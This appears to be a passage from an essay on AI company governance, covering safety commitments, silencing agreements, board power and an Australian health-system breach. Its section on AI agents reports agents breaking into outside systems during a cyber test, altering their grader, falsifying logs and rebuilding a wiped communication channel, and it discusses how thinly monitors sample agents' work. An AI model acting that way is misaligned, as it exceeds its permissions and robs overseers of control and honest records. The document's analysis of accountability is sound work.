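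Google published a framework days before the Seoul summit and updated it before the deadline. But when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, it published no safety report until about three weeks later, and that report was short. Sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its word. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and it had described the first release as experimental. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so Google has a defence on the wording. But a safety report is most useful before people start using a system, and the release was public even though Google called it experimental. Google never announced that it was changing a commitment, so outsiders had to find out for themselves how narrowly it interpreted the one it had made.

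Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, did worse. By the February 2025 deadline it had published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, and it promised a final version within three months. It missed that date without a public explanation and published the framework in August. In July it had released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, without a safety report, which it also published in August. A small company may have good reasons for being late, but it can give them in one sentence. A leader who misses a self-imposed deadline without explaining why fails both of the first two questions.

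Meta published its framework on time. Mark Zuckerberg has changed his position on whether to let anyone download Meta's most powerful models. He argued strongly for doing so in a 2024 essay, then wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released for download. He gave notice and cited new safety concerns, and he had never promised to publish every model. Keeping models private can also be more profitable, so outsiders can infer little about his motives from the change.

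**OpenAI's change of structure.** OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017, its founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money, and in 2019 they created one, with a cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit in control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. It withdrew this part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised conversion in October. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors, but investors' returns are no longer capped.

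OpenAI announced each of these steps, and Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money that safe and powerful AI required. Computing cost far more than the founders had expected, and that explains the change better than the existence of competitors does. Because investors and staff profited from the change, the reasons for it deserve close inspection. Two state officials with legal powers examined the plan and obtained concessions. None of the other changes faced a comparable outside challenge.

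Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public good. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. xAI did not announce the change, and later in 2024 Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

OpenAI has been less open about a change in how Altman describes AI's dangers. Marantz points out that Altman recruited people by warning that AI could kill everyone, and now mostly describes its benefits. Reassuring new research would be a respectable reason for the change, but Marantz says that Altman has not given this reason and has instead redefined the "alignment problem" to include such things as social media feeds that waste people's time. The term used to mean keeping a superhuman system from acting against humanity. A leader who has become less worried owes an explanation to those who joined because of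 the original warning.

### Agreements that stop staff from speaking

A leader can also control the evidence by paying others to keep quiet. If former employees are not allowed to criticise a company, a board or regulator cannot tell from their silence whether they have complaints. Saunders describes how OpenAI could have dismissed a member of its Safety Advisory Group for disagreeing about a dangerous system, then pressed that person to sign an agreement that prevented them from telling the public or the government.

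In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Saunders adds that OpenAI kept the terms secret from current staff, refused to negotiate, and played the matter down as the story was coming out. He had planned to leave quietly, but the agreement destroyed what remained of his trust in the company.

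Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares but should have. He added that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that his denial was false, but it does make him responsible for the terms. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. It did this only under pressure from staff and the press, so the reversal is weaker evidence of good faith than an earlier one would have been.

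Anthropic's agreements became public a few weeks later, when Habryka wrote on LessWrong that some former employees had signed secret promises not to criticise the company. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that it had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to shares people had earned. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had begun removing the terms on 1 June, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said former staff were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, answered that his agreement had been entirely clear, and had explicitly forbidden him to mention it until Anthropic released him.

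The threat at OpenAI was much more severe, because employees could lose pay they had already earned. Anthropic started changing its terms before anyone exposed them, but only after the OpenAI scandal, and it said nothing in public until Habryka wrote about them. Both companies had been saying publicly that they welcomed scrutiny of their safety work.

Meta has gone further than either in enforcing such a term. In March 2025, it used a 2017 severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her memoir, which was highly critical of Meta's leaders. Meta called the book's accusations outdated or false. Some may be, but the company could have answered them without silencing her.

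## Accountability and who can stop a leader

Honest information about a leader protects people only if somebody can act on it. If a board learns about the hospital attack but cannot delay the release or dismiss the chief executive, knowing about it does not make anyone safer.

The philosopher Karl Popper asked how to design institutions so that "even incompetent and dishonest rulers cannot do too much harm" (quoted in *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’*). He thought that political theorists since Plato had started from the wrong question by asking who should rule. Plato's answer was that the best people should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects his politics with his view of science. Scientists discover errors by exposing theories to criticism, and citizens can discover bad policies in a similar way if they are free to criticise the government and can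 remove it without violence. Popper's question matters even to people who are sure they have found a good leader, because a successor will inherit the same powers.

*Federalist 57* (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, defends the proposed American constitution. It argues that a constitution should first obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. In experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, power made people act more selfishly than they had thought right, which is a good reason to want both. A board following Madison would hire a chief executive who is likely to take the safety report seriously, and would also give somebody else the power to stop the release.

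Answerability means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask. Accountability also requires that this person can impose consequences, such as a veto, a penalty or removal. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction. They want companies to record who made each important decision, but warn that naming that person serves no purpose if the record cannot change anything.

### Character or regulation

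Some critics think the public pays too much attention to what executives are like. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, makes a similar case by comparison with other industries, such as food, where nobody relies on a chief executive having strong feelings about salmonella. A responsible executive can leave or give in to investors, so Freese wants rules, independent oversight and liability that still work when that happens.

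This is largely right. Lawmakers can require outside testing without judging anyone's character, which is a large advantage given how badly people read motives.

But rules are not enough. Food inspectors know what salmonella is and how to test for it, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous AI system. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a rule only moves discretion elsewhere, because people still have to define the danger, measure it and decide whether a particular system exceeds the limit. Much of that work takes place inside the company, where executives decide how thoroughly to look for danger.

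Leaders can also influence the rules. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. Meta set up its own fund soon afterwards. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. They may all believe that the laws they prefer would be best for the public, but they are all spending money to influence who will regulate them.

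Regulation therefore deserves more attention than character, as Aronoff and Freese argue, but character still affects whether regulation works. The best evidence of a leader's character may be how they treat people who can refuse them something. Whether an executive gives the safety team a veto, or dismisses the person who used it, is better evidence than the fears they describe in an interview.

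### Choosing good leaders and deterring bad ones

In a 1999 essay, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two uses of elections. Voters can use them to select leaders who will behave well without supervision, or to deter misconduct by threatening to remove leaders who commit it. A company's board can use its power over the chief executive in the same two ways.

A leader who cares only about personal gain will compare what misconduct offers with what dismissal would cost. Let *G* be the gain from misconduct, *V* the value of staying in office, *d* the weight the leader gives to the future, and *p* the chance that the board discovers the misconduct and dismisses the leader. The threat works if

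*p* × *d* × *V* > *G*.

Suppose a chief executive would gain 3 from misconduct. Future years in office are worth 10, but the executive discounts them by half, and so would lose 5 if dismissed. The threat of dismissal deters misconduct only if the chance of discovery and dismissal is more than 60 per cent, because only then is the expected loss greater than 3. The expected loss is 4 if the chance is 80 per cent, but only 2.5 if it is 50 per cent.

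A board is more likely to detect an executive's recklessness if it hires auditors and protects staff who report problems. It can also make dismissal more expensive for the executive, for example by paying them in shares they would forfeit. However, shares also increase what the executive gains from a reckless release that pushes up the share price.

Fearon found that choosing good leaders can get in the way of deterring misbehavior. If all possible leaders were alike, voters would lose nothing by replacing one who misbehaved, so they could be expected to do it. When leaders differ, voters also consider who will do better in future. They may keep a talented incumbent who has misbehaved because the likely replacement looks worse, and an incumbent who expects this has less to fear from misbehaving.

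Deterrence can also interfere with selection, as the economist Timothy Besley explained in the 2006 book *Principled Agents?*. Suppose that 50 of 100 leaders are bad, and that boards notice all misconduct. If the threat of dismissal deters nobody, all 50 reveal themselves, and the boards can replace them. If it deters 40 of them, the boards dismiss only 10. Of the 90 leaders who remain, 40 (44 per cent) are bad and waiting for a chance to act without risk. The public is better off while these 40 wait, but their good behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do once nobody can remove them.

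Some actions let a leader escape the possibility of removal. For example, a chief executive might persuade shareholders to approve a new structure without explaining that it gives the executive most of the votes. Even if the directors are certain to discover the deception the following week, they can no longer dismiss the executive, so the executive's expected loss from removal is zero.

Dismissing a leader is also a poor defence against irreversible acts. If the chief executive publishes a dangerous system for anyone to download, dismissal won't recall the copies. The directors might decide to keep the executive on to manage the emergency, because nobody else understands the system as well. An executive who foresees this has little reason to fear dismissal. Even a threat that the directors would certainly carry out can fail to deter some leaders. A threat that deters 19 leaders in 20 works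 well against false expense claims, but not against a release that could kill millions of people. Somebody therefore needs the power to refuse permission for such acts beforehand.

### What having to explain does to judgement

Accountability can also change how leaders think. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to others. They found that this made people more careful and self-critical only under particular conditions. People had to learn, before forming an opinion, that they would be accountable. The audience had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decisions. It also helped if people did not know the audience's views.

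When people knew the views of the audience they had to answer to, they tended to adopt them. When they had already committed themselves, they concentrated on defending what they had done. In some experiments, accountability made judgement worse, because people who expected to explain themselves gave weight to irrelevant details they would otherwise have ignored.

A board that says it wants the release on time is therefore likely to hear good arguments for releasing on time. If it asks about the safety report only after the company has announced the date, it will probably hear a defence of the date. It would do better to say before the tests begin that it will examine the decision, and to keep its own preference to itself. Most of the experiments involved students and small decisions, so they can't show how large these effects are in a boardroom. An executive with billions of dollars at stake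 has more reason to tell the board what it wants to hear than a student has to please a researcher.

The preference for judging people on how they decide rather than on how things turn out has an important exception. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, both or neither. The accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, which helped others make better forecasts. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing than the accuracy group.

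This result is consistent with the warnings about outcome bias. The forecasters made many predictions and soon learned how they had done, so luck largely evened out. A chief executive makes only a few decisions that could lead to catastrophe, and those can't be scored the same way. But they could predict how many serious faults outside testers will find, or how often users will get past the safeguards in the first month. A board could score dozens of such predictions each year and judge the rare, dangerous decisions by the reasoning behind them.

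### Three questions about saying no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside the company reviews its decisions, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI systems are building new ones too quickly for people to check?

Anyone with the power to say no must be able to stop a decision, not just object or ask for a delay. Before a rocket launch, controllers at each station report in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could not stop it themselves and had to persuade their managers. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask whether a company's decision to stop would last if its competitors carried on.

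Rosenbacke and colleagues use bank supervision as the model for outside checks. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that bank supervisors have other advantages. The bank does not choose whether to pay them, they can move step by step from a question to a warning to an order, and they can freeze a product or demand more capital. Access alone gives an evaluator none of these advantages. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, no AI company has yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

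Even strong powers don't help if nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures. It never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

The third question is about time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Checking can be slower than building, but the danger is that a company starts its next system before anyone has resolved the serious doubts about the last one. They therefore want each company to state in advance which checks it must finish before going further. OpenAI took about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic that its engineers noticed in May 2026.

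Rosenbacke and colleagues also set four tests for an answer. It must name a person, give the date when the arrangement took effect, include a number that others can measure, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop can pass the last test by admitting it. "Our safety committee reviews every major release" fails all four. A passing answer could name the head of safety and say that this person has been able to stop any release since 1 March. It could then report that they have reviewed 14 releases, changed five and stopped none, and that an outside observer watched them rehearse a stop in June. Outsiders can learn more from the number of changed decisions than from the number of stops, since frequent stops could mean either a vigilant reviewer or poor work earlier on.

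The evidence that this would work is modest. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older ways of checking power, from referees to product recalls, but they chose the examples themselves and don't show how often such methods succeed. They acknowledge that theory cannot prove their proposals will work, and they disclose that three of the researchers develop tools for such reviews. Still, a company can answer the questions without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and a refusal to answer is informative.

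### Who can remove the head of each company

The formal power to remove a chief executive differs a good deal between the major AI companies.

| Company | Who can remove its head | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A board whose members a nonprofit appoints | Staff and investors defeated a dismissal in 2023 |
| Anthropic | A board, many of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to choose | The founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes after the company lists its shares |
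| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to Alphabet's board | Alphabet's two founders hold about half of its votes |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the board |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's board | Elon Musk has enough votes to replace the board |

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had an unusually strong position on paper. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, most of them owned no shares in it, and investors could not vote them out. Four of the six voted to dismiss Altman for a lack of candour. They would have passed most of the tests that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, because they could name who had decided and when, and they had used their power to stop him. Altman was nevertheless reinstated within five days.

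The directors lost because the people and money that made OpenAI valuable could leave. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, supplied the company's computers and had rights to much of its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. Altman's dismissal also put at risk a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left in charge of an almost empty company while its former staff built the same systems at Microsoft, without the directors' oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the same weakness in their own proposal for outside supervision by contract, because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere.

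The directors made their position worse by telling Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, giving the staff no examples of what Altman had done, and appointing two temporary chief executives in three days. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 podcast interview that they had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them. They may have been right, but secrecy also kept them from winning over the people whose support they needed. A board that means to use this power needs written reasons, a successor who has agreed to serve, and some support among investors and senior staff.

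OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and under its agreements with two state attorneys general it has a safety committee that can halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the new structure took effect in October 2025. But almost all of the nonprofit's other directors also sat on the company's board, so the two boards would rarely disagree. If the committee halted a release, or even rehearsed doing so with outside observers, that would be better evidence that it can stop one than the written agreements are.

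**Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.** Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023. Its trustees own no shares in the company and choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Investors also choose some directors, so they are less likely to feel that strangers have taken their company from them, which was one cause of OpenAI's trouble. From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable, because trustees can make mistakes too. But if Mowshowitz has read the company's share filing correctly, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and they include Amodei and people who work for him, whom the Trust is supposed to restrain.

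Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, with a much smaller share of the stock. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but he can defeat the proposal alone. Musk said he wanted a limit on his control at Tesla, but no such limit exists at SpaceX, where he has a large majority of the votes. The directors of both companies can question their chief executive and resign in protest, and courts can penalise a founder who breaks the law, but these powers don't allow them to remove him.

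The head of Google DeepMind is an employee whom Alphabet can dismiss. That makes the head more accountable than Zuckerberg or Musk, but the accountability is to a company that sells AI products. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

Founders defend their control by arguing that ordinary shareholders would push for faster and riskier releases. They have a point. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back before they knew why the board had dismissed him, and a chief executive who fears shareholders may be less willing to spend a month on further tests. But the risk of relying on shareholders alone doesn't justify leaving founders accountable to nobody. A founder who wants protection from impatient investors could keep voting control and still give an outside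 body the power to stop dangerous releases.

### The breach of Australia's health system

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and entered several other government websites. OpenAI said this happened by accident while it was evaluating the model, and that the model accessed no personal health records. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks later.

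A Senate inquiry into AI then asked Altman and Amodei to appear at a hearing in Canberra on 1 October. It asked Amodei even though Anthropic said it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens senator who chairs the inquiry, said both men "must front up", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

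Anthropic and OpenAI did not attend the Australian Senate's AI hearing on October 1. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reports that both cited short notice, because the invitations had arrived late the previous week. OpenAI gave this reason itself and promised to stay in touch about further hearings. An unnamed person gave Anthropic's reason and said the company had asked for another date.

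Both companies instead sent senior staff to a separate inquiry by a joint parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia. Pearlman writes that Altman declined to appear in Sydney, but *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee had not asked for either chief executive.

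The absence of both men on 1 October is weak evidence against either, because they had less than a week's notice of a hearing on the other side of the world. That excuses them only for that date, and a chief executive who accepts a duty to answer should offer another, as Anthropic reportedly did. Altman had also spoken privately to Albanese, who expressed "extreme concern". A private call provides some accountability, because an elected prime minister is entitled to ask questions, but the public cannot judge the answers. Hanson-Young objected that "this can't all be done behind closed doors".

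In Sydney, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI would now tell those affected immediately, even if its information was incomplete, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Staff could also stop training if a model used the internet in ways it wasn't supposed to. He supported compulsory reporting of such incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", which was an easy promise for a competitor to make at that moment.

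Kwon made a serious attempt to answer, giving dates, admitting fault and presenting a new power to stop. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the evidence was still incomplete. Pearlman's account of the hearing does not name anyone at OpenAI who decided when and how to tell Australia, or describe a test of the new power.

The delay was a more serious fault than Altman's absence, because a government cannot protect its systems from a breach it doesn't know about. OpenAI had known for at least ten days before it sent the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, although the company had been constructive since.

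The case also shows how hard it is to design a reporting law. OpenAI found the breach by examining its own records after the Hugging Face incident. If a government punishes every reported breach severely, companies will have a reason not to look. Suppose a company loses 2 if it reports a breach, and 12 if it hides the breach and somebody else reveals it. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, hiding the breach loses an average of 1.2, so a selfish company would hide it. With a 30 per cent chance, the average loss rises to 3.6, so the company would report it. The government can encourage reporting by treating prompt reports leniently, punishing concealment heavily and having outsiders look for breaches.

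Australian politicians have proposed stronger consequences. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the joint committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. The government could then withhold permission to train models there, which matters because it cannot dismiss a chief executive in California or easily compel one to attend a hearing.

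EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes the joint committee's final report, which followed in November with more than 40 recommendations. OpenAI has had to explain itself and has been embarrassed, but it will not be fully accountable to Australia until the government acts on these recommendations.

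Those who hold companies to account have interests of their own. The Australian government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and the official review argues that their presence would give the government more influence over them. It might also make ministers reluctant to offend them. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government vetted the joint committee's letter of recommendations. The accusation may be wrong, but a committee can do little to hold anyone to account if ministers can edit its letters.

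UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes an October session in which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI was not on the panel. Hearing the former employees first gave the committee some of the inside knowledge that Lerner and Tetlock found an audience needs. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the power to stop among the gaps in British regulation, along with compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

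### Who answers for what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as searching websites and writing and running code. One of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security agency, explains that OpenAI had given its models a test designed to measure their maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some people described the agent as going rogue. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected in comments to the Science Media Centre that the phrase suggests the agent has a mind or motive of its own. The phrase also draws attention away from the people who ran the test.

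Even so, nobody at OpenAI chose the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on the UN panel's account, write that the agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used to communicate, the agents built another within days. It would be unfair to blame an engineer for each of those acts as if the engineer had performed it. The people who decided to run the agents with that task, those permissions and that amount of supervision should be held accountable. The quality of their decision depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen, and they can't avoid that question by blaming the machine.

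Identifying those people requires records. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system should record what the agent does, because an agent could falsify a log it kept itself. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

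AI companies are delegating more of their own work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work there each week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people review at most about one in a million of all records. OpenAI's published figures imply that it sent between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' records for further review.

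These numbers don't prove that supervision is inadequate. The head of a bank doesn't read every transaction, and 50 well-chosen records may reveal more than 5,000 random ones. But choosing those records depends on other AI systems, which may share the faults they are meant to detect. An executive who relies on these systems should know how often they miss problems and have someone outside the company check that figure.

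Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a system. These people are usually safety officers, chief scientists, chief executives or committees. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating these decisions to agents too, because human approval will slow a process in which agents do everything else. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for people.

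Responsibility can also move to customers. A hospital's contract for an AI system may make the hospital liable for the system's mistakes. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and are less able to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a fault in the model, that will usually be the developer, but a hospital that ignores clear instructions should answer for doing so.

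A chief executive who let an AI agent approve releases would still be responsible for every release, because delegating that decision is itself a high-stakes decision. The board could dismiss the executive for delegating it. The board could also switch off the agent, but the threat of dismissal would not deter an agent with no salary, reputation or future in office to lose.

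## The interests of the people affected

A chief executive can be fully accountable to a board that cares only about the share price. The directors may question the release decision closely without asking about the patients of a hospital abroad, who have no say in choosing the directors or the company's regulators. Leaders therefore also have to meet a minimum standard in how they treat the people their decisions put at risk, including people who have no power over them.

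### Whose interests count

In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives are employees of the shareholders and should generally make them as much money as possible, within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In Friedman's view, an executive who spends the company's money on good causes is taxing the shareholders without their consent. American company law is close to this position. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) states that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups' interests only when this benefits shareholders financially.

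One advantage of Friedman's view is that shareholders can tell whether an executive has served them, while an executive with ten duties can use one to excuse failure in another. But Friedman relied on governments to make rules that protect everyone else. Few such rules yet cover what an AI system can do, and several AI companies spend heavily to influence the ones legislators are considering.

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman argued in 1984 that managers should look after a company's stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect the company's aims or is affected by its pursuit of them. Stakeholder theory at least includes the hospital's patients, but it doesn't settle how to weigh their interests against the investors'. Managers also tend to hear most from people who can hurt the company by leaving, such as customers and skilled staff.

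Some democratic theorists want affected people to have a say, as well as having their interests considered. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains that this is attractive because people with no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can't control.

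The principle is hard to apply because almost everything affects almost everyone. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) showed why it can't easily avoid this problem. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it. Investors voting on the release may choose to go ahead and endanger hospitals, while hospitals may choose a delay that costs investors money. The only way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible choice could affect, which usually means nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't settle who belongs in which decision, which was its original purpose.

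Being affected by a decision is also not enough to give someone a claim to a say in it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that appeals to the principle leave unclear what is wrong with affecting people without giving them a say. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it.

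In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. Nobody could hold such a vote on every software release, but a leader can use the same idea when weighing interests. Everyone a release could seriously harm should count in proportion to what they stand to lose, wherever they live, including people who cannot vote, such as those not yet born.

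### Adding up the benefits and harms

Suppose a company expects a new medical system to save 1,000 lives. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that attackers will turn the system into a weapon and kill 5 million people. The expected number of deaths is

5,000,000 / 10,000 = 500.

The simplest test compares total benefit with total harm. The release passes because on average it saves 500 more people than it kills, but its benefit is twice its harm, well short of Saunders's tenfold margin.

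The result depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the company's analysis is badly mistaken and the real chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

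(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002,

which means about 995 expected deaths. A small doubt about the analysis has wiped out almost the whole benefit.

Hansson also argues that averages are a much better guide to common events than to rare ones. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. The results of a single release don't average out in this way, because almost certainly nobody dies, but otherwise 5 million people do. A company could reply that its release is one of many gambles society takes, and that choosing the best average each time saves the most lives in the long run. Hansson accepts this for ordinary risks, but not for disasters as large as a nuclear war, which no number of good results elsewhere could make up for.

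The test should also cover every option, including delay. If the 1,000 lives would be saved over a year, waiting a month would mean saving about 83 fewer. If a month of testing would halve the chance of disaster, it would prevent 250 expected deaths. Waiting a month is therefore better than releasing now, which is still better than never releasing.

Adding up lives also leaves out who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could fix it, but he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so by the total we should send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to impose such a high risk on one individual.

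### Justifying the risk to each person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of that name. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. People can object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. To reject a principle reasonably, a person must show that it burdens them more than the alternatives would burden someone else.

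Risk is a problem for this theory. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a blameless driver kills Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life. If we judge the risk after his death, Bob's complaint is much stronger than anyone's wish to drive, so the theory would require a ban on driving. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now judge risks at least partly beforehand, when Bob faced a tiny chance of death and a near certainty of many benefits.

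Some complaints remain even if we judge a decision beforehand. Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life, lives under a flight path and faces a small risk from falling debris. He gains nothing from flying, so he seems entitled to reject it. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that leaves everyone free to live in their own way, even when that puts others at slight risk. An AI company could give the same reply, but it is weaker when the risk is 5 million deaths and people could keep their freedom under a rule that required more testing.

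Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to someone else is not enough, because one person could then be exploited for another's gain. Requiring each risk to bring the exposed person a benefit that outweighs it would ban most traffic. People can, however, exchange risks. One person accepts the danger from other people's cars in return for being allowed to drive, or lives near a factory that supplies others while someone else lives near a factory that supplies them. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks, and adds a condition of fairness so that a protected upper class can't leave the dangerous work to a lower class that gains almost nothing. Hansson proposes that people may put someone at risk only within a fair system of shared risks that leaves that person better off.

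The three tests give different answers to the medical release depending on who is in danger and who benefits.

| Who bears the risk and who benefits | Total benefit and harm | Scanlon, judged beforehand | Hansson |
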